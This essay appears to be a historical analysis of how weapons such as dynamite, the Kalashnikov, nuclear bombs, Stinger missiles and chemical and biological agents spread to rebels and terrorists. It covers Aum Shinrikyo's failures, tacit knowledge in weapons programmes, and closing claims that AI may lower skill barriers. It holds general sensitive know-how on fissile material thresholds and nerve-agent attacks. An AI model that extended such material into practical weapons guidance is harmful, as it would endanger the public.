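The theory also explains why dynamite was attractive much better than it explains how often people used it in bombings. Very few of the many people who could buy dynamite bombed anyone. If the 1,291 bombings cover the whole period from 1867 to 1934, the dates Stiles gives for the wave, there were about nineteen a year worldwide.

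### What the critics say

Deborah Avant, a political scientist who otherwise admires the book, notes that nearly every feature on Cronin's list also makes a technology useful for good purposes. She worries that regulation could stop the good uses along with the bad, and that Cronin says too little about how to avoid this. Cronin replies only in general terms, calling for a middle way between a repressive state and one that leaves people unprotected. Avant is right about the difficulty, since dynamite spread so widely because it was useful to people who had no interest in violence. But her point doesn't count against the theory as an explanation.

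Avant's second complaint is that Cronin treats the state as the natural source of order and ignores how technology helps governments do harm. Cronin answers that she set out to study how non-state actors innovate, and that her book does describe abuses by states, including the National Guard's use of a Gatling gun against strikers at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892. That is a fair defence of the book's scope. But whether dynamite shifted power away from governments also depends on what governments gained in the same years. By 1914 they had better detectives, new political police and wider powers to deport people.

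Avant also asks, as a minor point, why Cronin chose dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle over other weapons. Cronin says she never meant to take a random sample. She wanted to know why these two weapons had such a large effect when technically better ones did not, and she says no other firearm has influenced political violence as much as the Kalashnikov. This is a reasonable way to find out what successful weapons have in common, but it can't show how often a new weapon with the same features will succeed.

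Randall Law, a historian of terrorism, objects to a model that Cronin borrowed from the political scientist David Rapoport. Rapoport divides modern terrorism into four waves, each with its own dominant ideology:

1. anarchists, from the late nineteenth century;
2. anti-colonial movements, in the mid-twentieth century;
3. the radical left, in the 1960s and 1970s;
4. religious extremists, since about 1980.

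Cronin links the waves to the technology of their time, with dynamite in the first and mobile digital devices in the fourth. Law complains that the model barely covers the terror of the French Revolution, an omission he says encourages scholars to define terrorism as something only non-state groups do. It also leaves out what he considers the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, by the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and sympathetic officials after the American Civil War.

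Cronin does not answer Law directly. Elsewhere in her response she writes that historians agree modern terrorism began with propaganda by the deed, which is the point he disputes. Law thinks her argument would survive without the four waves, but his example may weaken it more than he allows. White supremacists killed mainly with guns and rope, and they had help from local officials. If theirs was the largest terrorist campaign of the century, then large-scale terrorism did not require a new commercial technology, and support from local government could help terrorists more than a new explosive.

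Jennifer Spindel, another political scientist, asks why particular ideologies took hold when they did, and why some messages start global movements while others disappear. Cronin answers that malicious people and authoritarian governments choose which messages to amplify online. That may be true of social media, but it doesn't explain why anarchism appealed to Italian workers in 1890. Spindel also thinks the book's attention to jihadists distracts from its more general findings, and Cronin accepts this.

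Spindel's most useful observation is that Nobel could not know who used his dynamite, whereas some modern products send information back to the companies that made them. Cronin's response doesn't address this difference, but it is an important limit on the comparison, because a company that can see how customers use its product may be able to stop some of them from misusing it.

Matthew Ormsbee, in his review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, criticizes the comparison on different grounds. He doubts that the inventor of a powerful explosive could have failed to foresee its violent use, and he thinks it is a leap to draw lessons from that case for 3D printing or social media.

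### How the wave ended

Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium all passed laws against the criminal use of explosives between 1883 and 1886, and Switzerland followed in 1894. Hammes, drawing on Cronin, credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe. In the United States, which did not regulate explosives, anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. This contrast suggests that regulation helped, but Europe's worst decade for anarchist violence, the 1890s, came after most of these laws. Spain passed its first anti-anarchist law in July 1894, yet *The Pre-1914 Anarchist "Lone Wolf" Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) includes the bombing of a religious procession in Barcelona two years later. The laws probably made explosives somewhat harder to misuse, but they did not cover knives and pistols.

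Police forces also began to work together across borders. After an Italian anarchist murdered the Austrian empress in Switzerland in 1898, 21 countries sent delegates to a secret conference in Rome, the first international meeting against terrorism. All but Britain adopted its final report. Police officials met separately and made an unwritten agreement to share more information, which may have been the most valuable result. The conference also spread a French method of describing faces, at a time when most countries did not require passports. In 1904 ten governments signed a further agreement in St Petersburg on expelling anarchists and exchanging information, but Britain, France, Italy and the United States stayed out.

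Stiles reports that Cronin considers this cooperation essential to defeating the wave. Jensen, who has studied it in most detail, is more cautious, and cannot point to an attack that either agreement prevented. There is better evidence that ordinary intelligence work prevented attacks. London's Special Branch, founded in 1883 to deal with the Fenians, later stopped several anarchist bombings. After King Umberto's murder in 1900, Italy sent policemen and hired informers across Europe and the Americas. In June 1906 its police found three bombs beside a railway line that the king was about to use.

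Police work could also make things worse. In 1902 an anarchist informer used money from the Italian police in London to buy a revolver and shot at the king of Belgium. An informer in Barcelona planted some of the bombs he was supposed to help find. In 1911 a double agent used a ticket from the police to get into the Kiev opera, where he shot the Russian prime minister. Brutal repression also made martyrs, whom other anarchists then avenged.

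Jensen attributes the decline in anarchist violence mostly to political and social change, and comparing countries supports him. After 1900 the Italian government under Giovanni Giolitti tolerated strikes and unions, which gave angry workers another way to fight. Giolitti also refused to pass special anti-anarchist laws, and kept anarchists out of the newspapers where he could. In France, many anarchists moved into the unions. Anarchist violence declined in both countries. In Spain, where unions stayed weak and police tortured prisoners, the attacks continued. Spain had signed the St Petersburg agreement and Italy had not, so signing it wasn't decisive. Britain had the largest union movement in the world and saw few anarchist attacks, even though it sheltered many anarchist exiles.

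Italy improved its police in the same years that it tolerated strikes, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much each contributed. But reform is the best explanation overall, because it accounts for why countries with the same explosives on sale had such different amounts of violence.

Rapoport, as summarised by Bantman, instead thinks that international cooperation failed because governments had conflicting interests, and that the experience of the First World War dampened enthusiasm for assassination. The war cannot explain the decline in Italy and France, which began more than a decade earlier. Elsewhere, attacks continued after the war, including the killings in Barcelona and the Wall Street bombing. The war did contribute indirectly through the Bolshevik revolution of 1917, which replaced anarchism as the great threat in the newspapers and as a model for many revolutionaries.

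The last surge faded after the mid-1920s, as prosperity returned to much of Europe and the Americas and dictatorships in Russia, Italy and Spain crushed the anarchists. Police forces founded Interpol's predecessor in the same decade, too late for it to make much difference.

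## Nuclear weapons and the Kalashnikov rifle, 1945–1991

In October 1945, two months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, George Orwell wrote in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the new weapon seemed, from President Truman's remarks, to take an enormous industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the cost at $2 billion. Orwell recalled that, while the bomb was only a rumour, people had supposed almost anybody could have one once physicists split the atom.

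Orwell proposed that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple, though he admitted there must be exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He credited the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians, Ethiopians and Moroccans could all fight for independence, sometimes successfully. He argued that every later weapon had favoured governments over individuals and industrial countries over poor ones.

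Orwell's rule leaves out training and supply, so he underestimated how much the musket helped governments. He did allow for defence, writing that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

From this he predicted that two or three super-states would divide the world, the third led by China. They would tacitly agree never to use the bomb on each other and live in a permanent "cold war", a phrase he was among the first to use. Large wars would probably end, but so would any hope of revolt, leaving a world "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". He was right that the Soviet Union would soon have a bomb, which it tested in 1949, and the superpowers never used nuclear weapons on each other. But he was wrong about revolt, because within thirty years independence movements had ended nearly all of Europe's colonial empires, and the United States had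 lost a war in Vietnam despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. He also didn't consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out.

Orwell had written that a weapon or method of fighting that did not need huge industrial plants might reverse the trend. Rebels soon had a rifle and a style of guerrilla war that nearly fit this description, although much of their equipment came from Soviet factories.

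### Why only governments have built the bomb

No non-state group has built a nuclear weapon, and the main obstacle is obtaining fissile material rather than designing the bomb. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists without access to secret work tried to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years.

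They did not have to make the fissile material, which sustains the explosive chain reaction and in practice is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and weapons programmes usually raise that share to about 90%, which can take thousands of centrifuges. To get plutonium, a country needs a reactor and a plant to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. The United States spent most of the money for its first bombs on factories for these materials.

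Such factories are hard to hide because they need large buildings, skilled staff and specialised parts that few companies make. Buyers of these parts leave a trail, as A. Q. Khan's customers did. A government can keep a plant secret for some years on its own territory, but an insurgent group would have to protect one from every air force and intelligence agency that wanted to destroy it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, added a legal barrier. It recognised the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-armed, and committed them to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. They also accepted safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks each country's records of its nuclear material, measures samples, and installs seals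 and cameras. The agency looks for the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium, or of enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which it treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Safeguards are aimed at governments, but careful records also make theft easier to notice.

A group could avoid the industrial work by stealing fissile material or persuading a government to hand some over. Governments have given rebels rifles, mines and missiles, but as far as anyone knows, none has given them a nuclear weapon. A sponsor could not control what the group did with the bomb, and would risk terrible retaliation if investigators traced the weapon back to the sponsor.

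Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, about seven did. South Africa later dismantled its small arsenal, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

The treaty only partly explains why so few countries built the bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for one, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Sweden gave up its programme largely because its leaders decided that a bomb would not make the country safer. Kennedy was also giving a warning that governments acted on, so the gap between his numbers and the outcome doesn't prove that he misjudged the danger. Many forecasters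 of the time were counting countries that would be able to build a bomb, and those forecasts were much more accurate. Germany, Japan and several others could build one today but choose not to.

People who want similar controls on AI often cite this record. The nuclear controls applied to a physical ingredient that is rare, expensive to make and hard to hide, and they had the support of two rival superpowers that both wanted few states to have nuclear weapons.

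### How the Kalashnikov spread

The Soviet army adopted Mikhail Kalashnikov's automatic rifle, the AK-47, in the late 1940s. Like nuclear weapons, it was a closed technology at first. Stalin thought it gave his soldiers a distinct advantage and kept it secret. The Soviet Union armed North Korea for its war with the South but did not send the new rifle. Newspaper readers around the world first saw it during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, in a photograph of a rebel with one.

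Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, reversed the policy. He used the rifle to win allies and to earn something from abroad when the rouble had no value outside the Soviet Union. Cronin, as quoted in Law and colleagues, calls the Kalashnikov "a form of global Soviet currency". Within a few years, factories in China, Egypt, Poland, East Germany and other friendly countries were making the rifle or its variants. Yugoslavia copied it by taking one apart. Gunsmiths in Pakistan's tribal areas eventually made copies by hand, which nobody could do with a nuclear weapon.

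The Soviet government and its allies spread the Kalashnikov mostly on purpose, to gain influence, whereas dynamite had spread because mining companies wanted to buy it. Once several countries had factories making the rifle, however, the Soviet government could no longer decide who got it. Tens of thousands reached legal and illegal markets, according to Hammes, and rebels sometimes used them against the governments that had made them.

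Cronin says Kalashnikovs outnumber the next most common family of rifles, the American M-16, by five to ten times. She also cites a journalist's estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. This can only be a rough guess, because few countries at war record which model of rifle killed someone.

The Kalashnikov was light, simple and very reliable. Hammes argues that it gave small insurgent units at least equal firepower in close fights, and that this was a large advantage because insurgents usually chose when to start the fight. This is plausible for ambushes. But many governments bought the same rifle, so over time it gave rebels equality at short range rather than superiority. Their only defence against aircraft and artillery was still to hide.

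### Did the rifle help rebels win?

Cronin takes her main statistic from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. She cautions that the Kalashnikov is not the only reason for the rise, but thinks it is an important one that scholars have neglected. The percentages don't take account of what weapons the rebels carried, so they are not a direct test of her explanation.

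The timing of rebel victories only loosely matches the spread of the Kalashnikov. The Viet Minh defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 with artillery they had dragged into the hills, two years before the Kalashnikov appeared in the newspapers. Fidel Castro took Havana in January 1959, when the rifle had only begun to spread. The rifle contributed little to either victory, and both inspired later rebels.

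Decolonisation is another possible cause. A colonial power that tired of a war could withdraw, but a government fighting for its own capital cannot. France had largely broken the rebel army inside Algeria by 1960, yet it left in 1962. The effect of such withdrawals on Cronin's percentages depends on whether they include colonial wars, which the database lists separately from civil wars. Even if they don't, decolonisation would matter because it created dozens of new states with small and inexperienced armies.

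The political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson looked for the cause in the armies that rebels fought. In a 2009 study of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, they recorded whether the government won, drew or lost, and measured how mechanised its army was by the number of soldiers per vehicle. More mechanised armies did worse. Lyall and Wilson argue that such armies learn less about the people around them. Nineteenth-century soldiers took much of their food from the countryside, so they had to deal with villagers every day. A modern army brings its own supplies and patrols in vehicles, which makes it harder to tell insurgents from civilians, or to reward and punish the right people.

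They date the change to the years after the First World War, when armies began to mechanise. If they are right, governments started losing more often decades before the Kalashnikov existed. The weakness of their argument is that highly mechanised armies often belong to rich countries fighting far from home, which have other reasons to give up. Later research by Van Wie and Jacob Walden also complicated the argument. They used the rotation of American and British units in Iraq to compare different kinds of force in similar places, and concluded that researchers should consider how commanders use their troops as well as how many vehicles the troops have.

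*International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) studies how rebels fought rather than whether they won. It classifies 147 civil wars that started between 1944 and 2004, each with more than 1,000 deaths, by the weapons that the two sides used in the first year. It defines heavy weapons as artillery and armoured vehicles.

| Type of civil war | Who had heavy weapons | Started 1944–1990 | Started 1991–2004 |
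|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular (guerrilla) | Government only | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Conventional | Both sides | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Symmetric non-conventional | Neither side | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |

Kalyvas and Balcells attribute the many guerrilla wars of the Cold War to three things that reinforced each other. The Soviet Union and its allies supplied weapons, advisers and training, with China, Cuba, Libya and the Palestine Liberation Organization among the trainers. Marxist beliefs led educated young people to take great risks and convinced them that they could win. Writers such as Mao Zedong and Che Guevara taught a method in which a disciplined party took control of villages, governed them and built an army there. The superpowers also strengthened governments, and the United States put most of its effort into this. Rebels gained more, in their view, because help turned groups too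 weak to fight at all into groups that could keep a war going.

Guerrilla war became rarer after the Cold War ended, even though cheap weapons were pouring out of the former Soviet republics. About 1.4 guerrilla wars started each year before 1991, and about 0.9 a year afterwards. If easy access to rifles had been the main cause of insurgency, the number should have risen. *Does Warfare Matter* (2017), a follow-up, also links the change to the international system rather than to poverty, rough terrain or ethnic divisions within countries.

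The last row of the table is better evidence of the rifle's importance. Wars in which neither side had heavy weapons rose from six in 47 years to twelve in 14 years. In Congo-Brazzaville, where the army had effectively collapsed in 1992, party militias such as the Ninjas and the Cobras divided up the capital and fought mainly with small arms. Light weapons were enough because the state had little left to defend itself with.

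Kalyvas and Balcells also report, from preliminary research, that governments are more likely to win guerrilla wars than wars of the other two kinds. This counts against the idea that a guerrilla's rifle explains why rebels win. It is still consistent with the rise in rebel victories, since guerrillas could win more often than earlier guerrillas had and still win less often than rebels with tanks.

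The Kalashnikov probably made insurgents more dangerous in battle and cheaper for a sponsor to equip. The end of empire, superpower support and the way modern armies fight are better explanations for the rise in rebel victories. Most of the rifle's early spread also depended on superpower support, so the two are hard to separate as causes.

### The Stinger in Afghanistan

The Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan in December 1979, and by 1983 it had at least 500 helicopters there. In the early years, the mujahideen, the Afghan guerrillas, feared them more than any other weapon. Kunkle (2023), in *The Cobra and the Mongoose*, describes how the United States looked for a way to counter the helicopters that nobody could trace to Washington. It first helped supply Soviet-designed SA-7 missiles, which homed in on engine heat but could be fooled by flares, and then the British Blowpipe missile,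 which an operator had to steer by hand. After a year in the field, the Blowpipe had no confirmed kills.

The Stinger was the American army's own missile. It weighed about 35 pounds with its launcher and could lock on to an aircraft from any direction, and the flares that Soviet helicopters then carried did not divert it. The operator could run after firing. The CIA delivered Stingers to Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, which trained Afghans for three weeks in groups of about twenty. On 25 September 1986 a team fired four or five missiles and destroyed three helicopters.

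Estimates of how well the missile worked after that differ widely. Kunkle puts the chance that a Stinger would bring down an aircraft at roughly 20%, compared with 3% for an SA-7. The ISI, however, counted hits for 75% of the 187 missiles fired up to August 1987, and a guerrilla commander told the journalist Weintraub that his side succeeded about 70% of the time. Kunkle trusts the ISI's count because the agency tracked every missile. But the ISI wanted the deliveries to continue, and commanders who hoped for more missiles had a reason to report success. The ISI's figure implies about 140 hits in less than a year, while official Russian figures give 446 aircraft lost to all causes in the entire war. The two totals may not cover the same aircraft, but the comparison suggests that 75% is too high.

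The Stinger missile changed how Soviet pilots flew. Jets stayed above its range of 10,000 feet and bombed less accurately, helicopter crews flew very low and attacked less often, and commanders passed the riskiest missions to the Afghan government's air force. By the summer of 1987 Soviet aircraft had stopped using half of Afghanistan's airspace. The missile's most effective period lasted less than a year, until engineers fitted aircraft with better flares, infrared beacons and devices that dispersed exhaust heat. The Soviets lost fewer than fifty aircraft in 1988, and the French scholar Olivier Roy judged that the Stinger was no longer decisive by 1989.

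Many Americans believed that the Stinger missile had won the war in Afghanistan. Congressman Charlie Wilson, who had championed aid to the mujahideen, told the Washington Post in 1989 that the Stinger had made Soviet helicopters useless and forced the Russians to fight on foot. CBS News had told its viewers much the same the year before, according to The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015).

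Soviet records point to a different cause. *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009) dates the decision to withdraw to 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and attributes the delay to worries about losing face and about Afghanistan's stability. In February 1986, seven months before the first Stinger attack, Gorbachev announced plans to give Afghan forces more of the fighting and to step up negotiations. That November, according to his aide's notes in *Politburo Session 13 November 1986* (Chernyaev, 1986), he complained to the Politburo that people were getting used to the war and that some thought it could last another 20 or 30 years. He set a two-year deadline for leaving. Kunkle, citing the political scientist Alan Kuperman, adds that nobody at the meeting mentioned the Stinger.

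That silence is weak evidence, because the missile had been in use for only seven weeks. The earlier dates are much stronger evidence, and make it very unlikely that the Stinger caused the decision. Kunkle goes further and says it had little or no effect on the withdrawal. It may still have mattered between 1986 and 1989, by giving Gorbachev more reason not to reverse the decision and escalate. The diplomats Weintraub spoke to thought at the time that the added military pressure might be one factor pushing Moscow towards a settlement.

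The mujahideen could not make or repair Stingers and depended on the United States for each new delivery, so decisions in Washington mattered as much as anything the guerrillas did. In 1985 President Reagan talked to Gorbachev about the withdrawal of all outside forces, but by 1988, according to the National Security Archive (2019), American officials insisted on continuing to arm the mujahideen.

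The United States had much less control over missiles once it had delivered them. The ISI kept as many as 200. Guerrilla commanders hoarded theirs for the struggle they expected after the Soviets left, or as a mark of status. Soviet special forces captured some in early 1987, and Iran displayed several in a parade that September, reportedly after buying them from two commanders for $1 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Terror Use of Afghan Rebel Missiles Feared* (1988) reported that the United States had shipped many hundreds by March 1988, perhaps more than 1,000, but that only 100 to 200 were thought to be with guerrillas inside Afghanistan. Officials already worried that terrorists would get the rest.

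In the 1990s the CIA set aside $65 million to buy back the Stinger missiles, mainly because it feared for civilian airliners. The programme had little success, and an estimated 300 to 600 Stingers were still in the region late in the decade. When American forces prepared to invade Afghanistan in 2001, US intelligence thought the Taliban had about 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s*. No Stinger is confirmed to have shot down an American aircraft during the invasion.

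## Why groups that sought mass-casualty weapons mostly failed, 1990–2012

Unlike the Afghan guerrillas, who got their most advanced weapon from a government, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo tried in the 1990s to make its own weapons of mass destruction. It killed 20 people in two nerve gas attacks. It also worked on biological weapons for years but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them.

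Many Americans expected worse to follow. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No group did so in that time, most likely because these weapons took more skill than people assumed and most groups preferred other weapons.

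### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded the cult Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, roughly two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could prevent, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should bring about. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won only a handful of votes. By then its members had murdered a disillusioned follower, a lawyer, and the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son.

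The best account of the weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them closely about the biological programme before, because Japanese investigators were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The former leaders were recalling events from up to twenty years earlier, so the details are uncertain.

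The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral research on viruses, but the cult needed someone who could work with bacteria. In 1990 it released what it hoped was a deadly toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. One member fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. In 1993 the cult released anthrax from the roof of its own building in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

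Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, and that other obstacles would probably have stopped it if it had. The way the cult worked also hindered it. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks themselves, and according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), they often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The Japanese police were remarkably lax, but fear of them still interrupted the work several times. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It also wasted effort on fantasies. Members searched an archive in Serbia for Nikola Tesla's ideas about earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

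Aum's chemical programme did better than its biological one. The cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Danzig's explanation is that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can get much further with written instructions. Most of the cult's attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents still failed, although it killed a man in Osaka in December 1994 with VX, another nerve agent. An accident had closed its sarin plant the summer before the Tokyo attack, and it had tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers.

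### The anthrax letters and September 11

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI spent 600,000 hours on the case and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed it, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so the case against him never went to trial.

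At the FBI's request, the National Research Council independently assessed the bureau's scientific work. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) agreed that the spores could have come from a flask at the army laboratory, but judged the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. It concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The review did not assess the rest of the criminal evidence or give an opinion on Ivins's guilt.

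If the FBI was right, one trained insider did more harm with a biological weapon than Aum, a cult of 10,000 people. A government would have supplied him with the training, equipment and bacteria that the cult lacked. The letters would then show the risk from people who work in government laboratories, but would be poor evidence of what an outsider could do. The reviewers also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the attacker needed, so the letters don't show whether the material was easy or hard to make.

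The September 11 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, about 150 times as many as Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks combined. They took flying lessons, then used knives to hijack airliners. Hijackings and suicide attacks were familiar, but nobody had combined them in this way. The difficulty of making advanced weapons therefore doesn't firmly limit how many people a small group can kill.

### Why written instructions were not enough

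The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, developed the best-known account of why weapons are hard to copy. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send to a stranger, from tacit knowledge. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which children don't learn from a list of instructions.

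Building a weapon takes both written knowledge and skills learned through practice. Physicists on the Manhattan Project thought that designing the bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. The Los Alamos laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. People who have solved such problems can teach others by working beside them, but they cannot put everything they learned into a blueprint. Anyone who has only the blueprint must therefore repeat much of the original trial and error.

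In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence something close to a blueprint of the American plutonium bomb, including a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

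Dennis gives another example, from the United States, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. In 1952 the country opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests still failed, one so badly that it left the tower holding the device standing. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, but Dennis thinks this did little to speed up its programme.

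None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, and the Livermore designers failed partly because they were trying new designs and materials. The novices in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design but never had to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

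This evidence fits well with Dennis's conclusion that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't be stopped altogether. Governments can usually tolerate such delays, but a group hiding from the police is more likely to be discovered the longer its work takes.

### Why large biological programmes struggled

Biological weapons don't need the rare materials that limit nuclear ones, but they are harder to make than many people have assumed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that success depends both on gathering the right information and experts and on how a programme organises and manages them. Living organisms change and are sensitive to handling, so a method that works in one laboratory can fail in another. The American and Soviet programmes both suffered long delays when they moved work between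 sites, and Aum had the same trouble when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

A 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, compares five programmes. The book counts a programme as successful if it produced a weapon that could cause mass casualties when delivered. The table is based on the summaries and replies in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, where four reviewers discussed the book with its author.

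| Programme | Advantages | What held it back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Complete research, production and testing facilities | Low priority, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation | Working weapons that did not suit the armed forces |
| Soviet Union | Huge budget, long scientific tradition | Secrecy, political interference, falsified results | Working weapons, but none based on genetically engineered agents |
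| Iraq | Reasonably strong scientific base | Party loyalists replaced scientists; fear and violence | No working weapon |
| South Africa | Freedom from political and military control | A director who used the programme for personal gain | Assassination weapons only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Money and a stable base | The wrong expertise, interruptions, no help from a state | No working weapon |

Secrecy contributed to the problems of every programme except the American one. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Hiding the work raised its cost and kept scientists apart. Covert programmes also tended to choose people for their loyalty rather than their expertise. The treaty had no inspectors, but it still made the work harder by forcing programmes to hide it.

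Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, thinks the definition of success leads people to overlook a danger. Armies want weapons that are predictable and spare their own troops, while someone who only wants to kill many people needs neither. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans believes it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the leak was an accident, and that an agent becomes a weapon only once its makers have found and tested a way to deliver it. This definition is reasonable but doesn't fully answer Hymans, because terrorists could do great harm with something that no army would accept. The difficulties of the American and Soviet programmes may therefore make the terrorists' task look harder than it is. Terrorists would still need to obtain the agent and produce it,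 however, and Aum probably failed to obtain it.

Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wonders whether governments should let hostile groups waste their time on biological weapons. After his failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become interested in these weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects Montgomery's idea because a group left alone gets the stability that a weapons programme needs, and because US intelligence has a poor record of judging how far such programmes have got.

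### Why most groups prefer guns and bombs

Most terrorist groups have never seriously tried to do what Aum did. The political scientist Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian explained why in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes a group's money and time and damages its reputation. Engineers normally prevent such failures by testing, but tests attract the attention of police and informers. Few members are scientists, and trying to recruit them from outside risks exposing the group. Guns and several types of bomb are dependable, and accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

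Many groups also have supporters they don't want to harm, and an infectious disease could spread to them. Philip Egert, another of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reviewers, points out that an armed group can often do enormous damage with what it already has. He asks why a group like the Islamic State, which briefly controlled Iraq's Mosul Dam in 2014, would spend years on a biological weapon that might not work when it could threaten to blow up a dam.

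This conservatism applies much more to inventing technology than to adopting it. Terrorist groups readily take up products that companies have already made reliable, as the Islamic State did with social media and encrypted messaging. Cronin accepts that most attacks still rely on familiar weapons, but thinks digital technology is gradually changing what groups choose. Small groups can now mobilise followers, strike at a distance and coordinate complex systems, which together used to require a national army.

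CSIS expects AI to weaken some of the reasons for caution. AI lets people with little training do work that once needed an expert, and can help them learn from their mistakes. Indian investigators reportedly allege that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosive devices. Byman and Subrahmanian also note that advanced models increasingly outperform experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

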